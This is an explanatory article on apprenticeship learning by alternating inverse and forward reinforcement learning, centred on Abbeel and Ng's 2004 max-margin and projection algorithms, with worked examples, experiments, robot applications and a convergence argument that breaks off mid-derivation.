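# Apprenticeship learning by alternating inverse and forward reinforcement learning, and its guarantees

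## Learning a task from demonstrations when the reward is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each situation the agent can be in, and searches for behaviour that collects a high total score. In apprenticeship learning, the agent isn't given the reward function. It has a record of what the expert did, and usually a model or simulator of the environment, and must perform about as well as the expert under the unknown reward function.

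One family of methods guesses a reward under which the expert does better than the learner, finds behaviour that does well under that reward, then revises the guess and repeats. When the setting is defined precisely, mathematics gives fairly exact answers about whether this process converges, how quickly, and how good the resulting behaviour is.

### Markov decision processes

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for where each action leads, a distribution $D$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, and a reward function $R(s)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

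$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

The discount factor also keeps the sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose a car is driving on a two-lane road. The states are "left lane" and "right lane", and at each step the driver picks the lane for the next step. The car starts on the left, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each step earns a reward of 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left. A driver who moves right at once and stays there earns a total discounted reward of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. Staying left forever earns 0, and switching lanes at every step earns about 4.74. Moving right and staying there is optimal, and any standard planning algorithm can find this policy in an MDP this small.

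*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses MDP\R to denote a Markov decision process without its reward function. In a driving task, the agent knows which lane each action leads to but has no information about which lane is better.

### Why the reward may be missing

Abbeel and Ng's motivating example is highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs a number for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng say they could not confidently write the numbers down, even though they can drive. They suggest that a driver really maximises "personal happiness", but an algorithm can't use that goal until someone expresses it as a function of the state of the road. In practice engineers tweak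 the reward until the behaviour looks right, and the behaviour is quite sensitive to the tweaking, as Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a much simpler task with the same problem, inserting a peg using camera pixels.

One way out is to do without a reward. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem: the inputs are the states the expert was in, the labels are the actions the expert took, and the learner fits a policy that predicts the label from the input. With few states this is just counting. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the expert took action $a$ in state $s$, the cloned policy is

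$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}.$$

A textbook chapter on *imitation learning* applies this to the mountain car problem, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. It uses 10 expert runs and cuts position and speed into 10 bins each. That makes 100 cells, and for any cell the expert never passed through, the formula reads zero over zero. Cloning needs no planning and no model of the environment, which is a real attraction, but it has little to go on once the learner drifts somewhere the expert did not go. (Copying the expert's path instead of the expert's actions can work for a robot arm. On a highway, as Abbeel and Ng note, the traffic is different every time.)

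### Inferring the reward, and why the answer is not unique

The alternative is to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Ng and Russell (2000) studied this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is given an MDP without its reward, along with the behaviour of an expert who acts optimally in it, and must find the reward. A reward is useful because it also applies in situations that no demonstration covered, just as a driver who wants to avoid collisions wants to avoid them in any traffic.

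Unfortunately the problem has far too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included, so it is always one of them. Ng and Russell worked out the full set, and Jordan Alexander reproduces their condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Suppose the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state. That behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

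$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ lists the reward of each state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the expert's value from each starting state, so the inequality means that no single deviation leads to better states on average. On the two-lane road, with an expert who always picks the right lane, the inequality reduces to $r_{\text{right}} \ge r_{\text{left}}$. Half of all possible reward functions satisfy this, including those with right and left rewards of 1 and 0, 100 and 0, 0 and −3, or 7 and 7.

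*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes different ways in which these solutions are redundant. A constant reward explains any behaviour, rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and two substantially different rewards may still favour the same behaviour in the given environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data, so collecting more demonstrations does not solve the problem.

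*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this "degeneracy" and addresses it heuristically by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Ng and Russell also penalised large rewards, which pushes most states towards a reward of exactly zero. This method gives a single reward, but it is not guaranteed to be the expert's.

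How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner that only needs an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. On the two-lane road, any reward that ranks right strictly above left is good enough. Gleave and Toyer describe the worrying case, in which the candidate rewards differ in states that the demonstrations never reached. If the road also has a hard shoulder, an expert who keeps right gives evidence that the right lane is at least as good as the other two options, but no evidence about whether the shoulder is worse than the left lane. If the right lane is then closed for roadworks, the car may go to different places under two rewards that explained the expert equally well.

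To narrow the reward down further, the learner has to see the expert in more than one setting. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that a single task can never identify the reward, and that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every task only if they differ by a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, when the expert's objective includes a bonus for randomness, the learner can identify the reward up to a constant from demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

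### Linear rewards and the matching argument

Abbeel and Ng avoid the ambiguity about the reward by aiming only for a policy that performs as well as the expert. The reward their method finds does not have to be the true one.

The method relies on the reward being linear in known features. Let $\phi(s)$ be a vector of $k$ features of the state, each between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the car has just hit something, and another might be 1 when it is in the middle lane. The reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$ for some unknown weights $w$, with $\|w\|_1 \le 1$ so that rewards stay between −1 and 1. Somebody still has to choose the features, but listing what matters in driving is much easier than deciding how much each thing matters. In principle, the assumption doesn't rule out any reward, since any reward is linear if there is a separate feature for every state and action, but $k$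 is then very large.

With a linear reward the weights come out of the expectation:

$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right] = w \cdot E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations. Each entry is a discounted total over the whole run, which is why Syed and Schapire find the name somewhat misleading. The two-lane road has one feature for being in the left lane and one for the right. Keeping right gives $\mu = (1, 9)$, keeping left gives $(10, 0)$, and switching at every step gives roughly $(5.26, 4.74)$.

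Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy with $\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. Then for every $w$ with $\|w\|_2 \le 1$,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any $w$ with $\|w\|_1 \le 1$ also has $\|w\|_2 \le 1$, so the true weights fall under the bound, whatever they are. The learner never has to find out which $w$ the expert had in mind, because it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under all of them at once.

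Syed and Schapire observe that a learner that matches the expert performs neither much worse nor much better than the expert, because the bound holds in both directions. If the demonstrations come from a poor driver, the learner will also drive poorly.

In practice the learner estimates $\mu_E$ from $m$ demonstrations. It adds up the discounted features along each one and averages the totals. If $s_{j,t}$ is the state at step $t$ of demonstration $j$, then

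$$f_j = \phi(s_{j,0}) + \gamma\,\phi(s_{j,1}) + \gamma^2\,\phi(s_{j,2}) + \dots, \qquad \hat\mu_E = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m}{m}.$$

Real demonstrations end, but discounting makes the contribution of the missing later steps small. Abbeel and Ng cut each demonstration off after $\log_\gamma(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ steps, which introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 44 steps.

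### Mixed policies and occupancy measures

A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, may be unable to match $\mu_E$. On the two-lane road, deterministic policies reach only the three vectors above, so none of them matches an expert with $\mu_E = (5.5, 4.5)$. A mixed policy, which draws one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout, can match this expert. Its feature expectations are the average of the feature expectations of the policies it draws from, weighted by the probability of drawing each. If it is equally likely to keep right forever or keep left forever, its feature expectations are $\tfrac12(1,9) + \tfrac12(10,0) = (5.5, 4.5)$.

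It may seem odd to hand someone a controller that tosses a coin and then commits to one of two quite different driving styles. The occupancy measure shows how to avoid that. It is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state,

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

and dividing gives back a policy with the same counts: $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a) / \sum_{a'} d(s,a')$. In the left lane, the coin-tossing driver has a discounted count of 5 for "stay left" and 0.5 for "go right". The equivalent ordinary policy therefore moves right with probability $0.5/5.5$, or 1 in 11, at each step in the left lane, and stays right once there. An observer would notice the difference. Half of the coin-tossing cars never leave the left lane, whereas every car under the ordinary policy eventually does, with probability one. Yet the two have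 the same discounted counts and so the same value under every reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) credits the general theorem, that any mixed policy converts to a single stochastic policy of equal value, to Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008).

Occupancy measures also simplify the optimization. Value is linear in $d$, and the only constraints on $d$ are linear too. It must be nonnegative, and the discounted visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the discounted visits that lead into it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that finding the best policy, which is a nonconvex problem in the policy's own parameters, therefore becomes a linear program in $d$. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) also uses occupancy measures to write apprenticeship learning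 as a convex problem.

### The loop, and what it means for it to converge

The alternating methods share a template. Start with any policy, then:

1. Inverse step: choose or update the reward weights $w$ so that the expert scores better than the learner has so far.
2. Forward step: compute a policy that does well under the reward $w \cdot \phi$, by planning or reinforcement learning.
3. Compare the new policy with the expert. Stop if the gap is small enough, and otherwise go back to step 1.

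Ng and Russell's third algorithm, for an expert known only through sampled runs, already alternates between inverse and forward reinforcement learning, but it aims to find the reward and stops after a set number of rounds. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm stops when no allowed reward separates the expert from the learner's policies by more than $\varepsilon$. The procedure that Gleave and Toyer describe computes the best policy for the current weights, takes one gradient step on the weights, and repeats until the weights stop moving. Meeting any of these stopping conditions is ordinarily called convergence, though the conditions are different.

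Performance converges when the learner's value under the true reward approaches or exceeds the expert's. This follows from the matching argument without any claim about $w$, so the weights may keep changing from round to round while the performance gap closes.

The inferred reward converges when $w$ does, but the reward it converges to can be useless for choosing a policy. In the earlier example with $\mu_E = (5.5, 4.5)$, if the true reward is still 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left, the expert is imperfect and worth 4.5. From the left lane this expert sometimes stays and sometimes moves, and both choices are optimal only if the two lanes have the same reward. An inverse step that looks for a reward under which the expert is optimal will therefore score the lanes equally. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so the forward step may return "keep left forever", which is worth 0,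 the lowest possible value on this road, even though the reward has converged and explains the expert perfectly. The mixture of "keep left" and "keep right" from the coin toss, by contrast, matches $\mu_E$ exactly.

The reward-fitting objective is what the inverse step optimises, for instance the margin by which the expert beats the learner, or the distance between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's. It can level off at a local optimum when the problem is nonconvex. It can also level off above zero because $\hat\mu_E$ is a noisy estimate and, as Abbeel and Ng point out, may not be the feature expectations of any policy. In their algorithm the margin bounds the loss in performance, so driving the margin down is enough to limit that loss. An objective that compares actions state by state needs a separate argument to connect it to value, because a small disagreement about actions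 can matter much more in some states than in others.

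## Abbeel and Ng's algorithm of 2004

The margin in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is how much the expert outperforms the learner under the reward that makes this difference largest. Abbeel and Ng give two versions, max-margin and projection, with the same forward step. The max-margin version compares the expert with every policy found so far, which requires an optimisation solver. The projection version needs only a few multiplications because it compares the expert with a single running average.

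### The max-margin version

The algorithm takes as input an MDP without its reward, the features $\phi$, the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It also needs a planning or reinforcement learning method that can find the optimal policy for any reward of the form $w \cdot \phi$. Superscripts number the policies, and $\mu^{(j)}$ is short for $\mu(\pi^{(j)})$.

1. Pick any policy $\pi^{(0)}$, compute $\mu^{(0)}$, and set $i = 1$.
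2. Inverse step: find the weights $w^{(i)}$, of length at most 1, that maximise the expert's smallest lead over the policies found so far. Call that lead $t^{(i)}$.
3. If $t^{(i)} \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Forward step: compute the policy $\pi^{(i)}$ that is optimal for the reward $w^{(i)} \cdot \phi$.
5. Compute $\mu^{(i)}$, exactly or by averaging simulated runs. Add 1 to $i$ and go back to step 2.

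Under weights $w$, the expert leads policy $j$ by $w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$, so the inverse step solves

$$t^{(i)} = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; \min_{0 \le j \le i-1} \; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu^{(j)}).$$

A reward that puts the expert far ahead of one policy but level with another scores zero here, because only the smallest lead counts.

The forward step then finds a policy $\pi^{(i)}$ that is optimal for the reward $w^{(i)} \cdot \phi$. Under that reward, $\pi^{(i)}$ does at least as well as the expert, since the expert's own policy was among the candidates. Once $\pi^{(i)}$ joins the list, $w^{(i)}$ no longer puts the expert ahead of every policy on it, so the next inverse step has to find a different reward or report that no reward puts the expert far ahead of them all. Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions always stop, and they bound the number of rounds.

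To solve the inverse step, a program can treat the lead as a variable $t$ and maximise it subject to $w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu^{(j)} + t$ for every $j$ and $\|w\|_2 \le 1$. Ng and Russell's similar step in 2000 was a linear program. The limit on the Euclidean length of $w$ makes this one a quadratic program, which is still routine to solve. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. With $\mu_E$ labelled $+1$ and every $\mu^{(j)}$ labelled $-1$, the weights $w^{(i)}$ are the unit vector at right angles to the separating plane, so any off-the-shelf support vector machine package can compute them.

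The margin $t^{(i)}$ also has a geometric meaning. The feature expectations of all possible mixes of the policies found so far fill out a convex region, with the individual policies as its corners. As long as $\mu_E$ lies outside the region, the best $w$ points from the nearest point of the region straight towards $\mu_E$, and the lead under that $w$ equals the distance between them:

$$t^{(i)} = \min \left\{ \|\mu_E - \mu\|_2 \;:\; \mu = \sum_j \lambda_j \mu^{(j)}, \; \lambda_j \ge 0, \; \sum_j \lambda_j = 1 \right\}.$$

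If $\mu_E$ is inside the region, both sides are zero. So the test $t^{(i)} \le \varepsilon$ passes exactly when some mix of the policies found so far comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert.

### Getting one policy out of the set

When the loop stops, the algorithm returns all the policies it has found, $\pi^{(0)}, \dots, \pi^{(n)}$. The stopping test guarantees that

$$\text{for every } w \text{ with } \|w\|_2 \le 1, \text{ there is an } i \text{ with } w \cdot \mu^{(i)} \ge w \cdot \mu_E - \varepsilon.$$

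For each reward, the set contains a policy that does about as well as the expert, but it can be a different policy for each reward. The algorithm cannot determine which reward is the true one, so a person or another procedure still has to choose a policy from the set.

Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways to finish. The first is to have the designer try out the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably. This is reasonable for a task like driving, where people recognise good behaviour when they see it. The designer needs to examine at most $k+1$ policies, where $k$ is the number of features, however many rounds the loop ran. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point that is a mix of many points in $k$ dimensions is also a mix of at most $k+1$ of them, so $k+1$ policies are enough to build the mix nearest to $\mu_E$. Under any reward, the best of those policies scores at least as well as the mix, which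 is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert.

The other way needs no human and uses a second quadratic program to find the mixing weights $\lambda_j$ that bring $\sum_j \lambda_j \mu^{(j)}$ as close as possible to $\mu_E$. By the matching argument, the resulting mixed policy performs within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under every allowed reward. A person who chooses well, however, can get a policy that is better than the expert's.

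All of this assumes that the reward is exactly linear in the features. If the true reward has an extra part $\rho(s)$ that the features miss, Abbeel and Ng state that the loss grows only in proportion to the largest value of $|\rho|$. The extra part changes the value of any policy by at most $\max|\rho|/(1-\gamma)$, so it widens the gap between learner and expert by at most twice that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, missing up to 0.01 of reward per step could widen the gap by 2 points, where the largest possible total is 100. Small omissions are therefore tolerable, but leaving out an important feature, such as collisions, is not.

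### The projection version

The projection version drops the quadratic program from the inverse step. It doesn't track the whole region of possible mixes, only one point in it, $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\bar\mu^{(0)} = \mu^{(0)}$. The reward weights are simply the difference between the expert and this point, and the margin is the length of the difference:

$$w^{(i)} = \mu_E - \bar\mu^{(i-1)}, \qquad t^{(i)} = \|\mu_E - \bar\mu^{(i-1)}\|_2.$$

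These weights don't have length 1, but rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. If $t^{(i)} > \varepsilon$, the forward step computes the optimal policy and its feature expectations $\mu^{(i)}$, as before. Then $\bar\mu$ moves along the straight line towards $\mu^{(i)}$ and stops at the point on the line closest to $\mu_E$:

$$\bar\mu^{(i)} = \bar\mu^{(i-1)} + \alpha_i \left(\mu^{(i)} - \bar\mu^{(i-1)}\right), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{(\mu^{(i)} - \bar\mu^{(i-1)}) \cdot (\mu_E - \bar\mu^{(i-1)})}{\|\mu^{(i)} - \bar\mu^{(i-1)}\|_2^2}.$$

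This closest point is the orthogonal projection of $\mu_E$ onto the line, hence the name. Projecting onto the full set of achievable feature expectations would be impractical, because that set can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* gives the count as $|A|^{|S|}$, which has 9,865 digits for a 128-by-128 grid with four moves. The loop avoids listing the corners because a planner can find the best one for a given reward directly.

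*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* also adds a line to the algorithm that tracks the mixing weights. Whenever $\bar\mu$ moves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the way towards the new policy, the program multiplies every policy's weight by $1 - \alpha_i$ and then adds $\alpha_i$ to the new policy's weight. It therefore has a mixed policy at every round and doesn't need the closing quadratic program. The update makes sense only if $\alpha_i$ is between 0 and 1, which always holds when $\mu_E$ is exact. When $\mu_E$ is an estimate from demonstrations, $\alpha_i$ can exceed 1, which would give the other policies negative probabilities, so the program has to cap it at 1.

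### Three endless loops

Suppose the agent makes a single choice at the start, which puts it in one of three loops forever. Loop A shows the first feature at every step, loop B shows the second, and loop C shows neither. Ignore the starting state and scale the feature expectations so that a feature present at every step counts as 1. The three policies then have

$$\mu_A = (1, 0), \qquad \mu_B = (0, 1), \qquad \mu_C = (0, 0).$$

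The expert takes A in 60% of runs, B in 30% and C in 10%, so $\mu_E = 0.6\,\mu_A + 0.3\,\mu_B + 0.1\,\mu_C = (0.6, 0.3)$. Both versions start from C, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.671$ from $\mu_E$.

In the projection version, the first reward is $w = (0.6, 0.3)$. It scores A at 0.6, B at 0.3 and C at 0, so the forward step returns A. The line from C to A runs along the horizontal axis, and the point on it closest to the expert is $(0.6, 0)$, at a distance of 0.300. The next reward is $(0, 0.3)$, which favours B. The direction from $(0.6, 0)$ to B is $(-0.6, 1)$, so

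$$\alpha_2 = \frac{(-0.6, 1) \cdot (0, 0.3)}{0.6^2 + 1^2} = \frac{0.3}{1.36} = 0.221,$$

and the running point moves to $(0.6 - 0.132, \; 0.221) = (0.468, 0.221)$. Its distance from the expert is $\sqrt{0.132^2 + 0.079^2} = 0.154$. The next rounds go the same way:

| Forward step | Reward weights | Best loop | $\alpha$ | $\bar\mu$ afterwards | Distance to $\mu_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | C | | (0, 0) | 0.671 |
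| 1 | (0.600, 0.300) | A | 0.600 | (0.600, 0) | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0, 0.300) | B | 0.221 | (0.468, 0.221) | 0.154 |
| 3 | (0.132, 0.079) | A | 0.159 | (0.553, 0.185) | 0.124 |
| 4 | (0.047, 0.115) | B | 0.069 | (0.514, 0.242) | 0.104 |
| 5 | (0.040 + 0.046, 0.058) | A | 0.094 | (0.560, 0.219) | 0.090 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the projection version stops after the fifth forward step. Progress is slow because the learner starts with all its weight on loop C, which the expert uses in only 10% of runs. No forward step returns C, so its share can only shrink as A and B are added, from 40% after the first step to 31%, 26%, 24% and 22% over the next four.

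The max-margin version makes the same first two choices. With only C on the list, the best unit vector is $w = (0.894, 0.447)$, which points from C toward the expert. The margin is 0.671, and the forward step returns A. With C and A on the list, the best vector is $w = (0, 1)$. Under it the expert scores 0.3 and both policies score 0, so the margin is 0.3, and the forward step returns B. The three policies now form a triangle that contains $\mu_E$, so the margin is 0. The final quadratic program recovers the mix of 60%, 30% and 10% exactly.

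After two forward steps, both versions have found the same three policies. If the projection version stopped there and ran the final quadratic program on those policies, it too would match the expert exactly. It runs longer because its stopping test uses only one point in the triangle.

The last inverse step of the max-margin version returns $w = (0, 0)$. With any other weights, at least one loop would score higher than the expert, because $\mu_E$ is an average of all three. The algorithm therefore ends by matching the expert's behaviour perfectly while assigning zero reward everywhere. The distances also depend on the features' units, so rescaling the second feature could change the route.

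### The gridworld experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in each of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time the move failed and the agent went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature per region that was 1 when the agent was in it. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a randomly drawn positive reward, so about six regions had rewards on average, and Abbeel and Ng discarded grids with fewer than two. The discount factor was 0.99, so that rewards about as far away as the width of the grid still mattered. The expert followed the optimal policy.

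One experiment compared the max-margin and projection versions with $\mu_E$ known exactly. Over 30 iterations, averaged over 40 runs, the distance to the expert fell at a similar rate in both. The projection version did slightly better, whereas the max-margin version had done better on the three loops. For any given list of policies, the max-margin distance can't be larger than the projection distance, but the two versions choose different rewards and so collect different policies. On a grid with a very large number of policies, the extra optimisation in the max-margin version evidently didn't help. Since the projection version is also simpler, this result is a good argument for using it.

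Another experiment varied the number of demonstrations, from one up to 100,000, and compared the loop with three simpler learners:

- "Mimic the expert" copies the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert, and moves at random elsewhere.
- A stochastic policy uses one set of action probabilities per region, equal to the frequencies with which the expert took each action there.
- A majority-vote policy always takes the expert's most common action in the region.

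The loop came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were. The two region-based policies did better than mimicry when demonstrations were scarce, because they generalise from one cell to its neighbours. However, they never reached the expert's level, because the best move varies within a region.

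The result is impressive, but the set-up favours the loop. The loop had the exact transition probabilities and an exact planner, while the simpler learners used neither. Its features also matched exactly the regions that determined the reward. Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy in the set it returned, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. A user without the reward would have to choose a policy by inspection or use the mix, which aims only to match the expert. The experiment does show that when the reward is simple and the environment is known, a learner can learn much more from a few demonstrations by working out what the expert values than by copying the expert's moves.

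### The driving simulator

The second test was a simulated highway with three lanes. The learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic, and couldn't brake. Its five actions were steering into one of the three lanes and driving along the left or right verge. Sometimes driving on the verge was the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the closest car in its lane.

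One of the authors drove in five styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 samples per style at ten samples a second:

- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge.
- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars.
- *Right lane nasty*: drive on the right verge, but come back onto the road to hit cars in the right lane.
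- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle and ignore the other cars, which means crashing into all of them.

For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations, solving a discretised version of the problem in each forward step, and then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the scaled feature expectations, which are roughly shares of driving time, first for the demonstration and then for the chosen policy. The last column gives the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

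| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.133 / 0.090 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.063 / 0.105 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0 / 0 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 | −0.106 |
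| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0 / 0 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.009 |

The learned policy matches the driver closely for most styles. The match is weakest for the nasty style, where the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%. The learned policy also spent slightly more time in collisions, so it met the stated aim of that style, if anything, better than the driver did.

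The weights mostly make sense too, although the theory guarantees nothing about them. Collisions have a negative weight in the two nice styles, a positive weight in the two nasty ones, and a weight near zero for the driver who ignores other cars. For the nice driver, the weights also rank the lanes in the stated order, with 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, and both verges have negative weights. The middle and left weights are so close that their order could easily be due to chance.

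The driving test can't show whether the learned policies perform as well as the expert, which is what the theorem is about. As Abbeel and Ng acknowledge, nobody wrote down a true reward for any of the styles, so there was no way to score the policies against one. The evidence is that the videos look right and the feature expectations are similar. But the algorithm is designed to match feature expectations, so the table mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. It doesn't show whether the 15 features captured everything that mattered about a style. The people who picked each policy also knew which style they were looking for, and the guarantee for the final mix of policies doesn't cover a single policy picked by eye.

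### Early uses on robots

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes one of the first uses of the algorithm on a physical robot, a 13-pound model helicopter that learned to do flips, rolls and two kinds of steep sideways circle. The reward had 24 features, such as squared errors in position and squared changes in the controls. The team recorded a human pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the feature weights, but the policies from its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the final set of policies, so any single policy produced along the way may be terrible. That does no harm in a simulator, but it can crash a real helicopter.

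So the team adjusted the weights by hand, loosely following the algorithm by looking for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. The first flip controller, for instance, worked in simulation but oscillated in the air. The pilot's flips didn't oscillate, so the team raised the penalty on rapid changes in the controls, which produced the final controller.

Researchers made different changes for other robots. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (2007), Kolter, Abbeel and Ng worked with LittleDog, a four-legged robot that had to cross rough terrain. Even an expert struggles to specify every foothold for a whole crossing, so their method accepts separate advice about the overall path and individual steps, and fits one set of reward weights to both. It also tolerates some mistakes in the advice. In *Apprenticeship learning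 for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008), Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues used a few demonstrations to infer the trade-offs between costs for a robotic car in a parking lot.

By 2010 the helicopter work had moved away from alternating inverse and forward reinforcement learning. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, collected about ten demonstrations of a manoeuvre, kept roughly the best five, and inferred the path the pilot had been trying to fly. The reward then only had to penalise departures from that path, and a fairly wide range of weights worked. This is simpler than learning 24 trade-offs and suits aerobatic manoeuvres, which have a definite path to follow, but it wouldn't help with highway driving.

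### The algorithm in a 2026 textbook

The algorithm is still standard teaching material. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on Stanford courses, present the max-margin version as the first of three methods for inverse reinforcement learning. The second, maximum margin planning, requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's, and penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. They motivate it with the case of a suboptimal expert, for whom the 2004 inverse step may return $w = 0$ and $t = 0$, as happened with the three loops. This result is enough for a user who wants a policy, since a mix of the policies found matches the expert, but not for one who wants a reward to reuse elsewhere.

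The textbook version also returns something different. Abbeel and Ng return the whole set of policies, while Gammelli and colleagues return the last reward weights and the single policy whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. On the three loops, that policy is A, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$ from the expert, even though the margin is zero. If the true reward were the second feature alone, the expert's value would be 0.3 and loop A's would be 0. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the output of a textbook implementation only if it restores the final step of mixing the policies.

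## How fast Abbeel and Ng's loop converges

Every round of the loop requires solving a full planning problem, so the number of rounds largely determines what the method costs. Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop, with a margin of at most $\varepsilon$, after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. Assume for now that $\mu_E$ is exact and that the planner always finds an optimal policy.

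### Progress in a single round

Let $\bar\mu$ be the learner's current point, $d = \|\mu_E - \bar\mu\|_2$ its distance from the expert, and $\mu'$ the feature expectations of the next policy. Each of the $k$ feature expectations lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the feature expectations of any two policies are at most $D = \sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$ apart.

The new policy does at least as well as the expert under the current reward $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, so $w \cdot \mu' \ge w \cdot \mu_E$. Draw the line from $\bar\mu$ through $\mu_E$. Let $a$ be how far $\mu'$ lies along this line from $\bar\mu$, and let $b$ be its perpendicular distance from the line. Then $a \ge d$, because the inequality puts $\mu'$ at least as far along the line as $\mu_E$. Also $b \le D$, because the perpendicular distance can't exceed the full distance from $\mu'$ to $\mu_E$.

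By trigonometry, the distance after the projection step is

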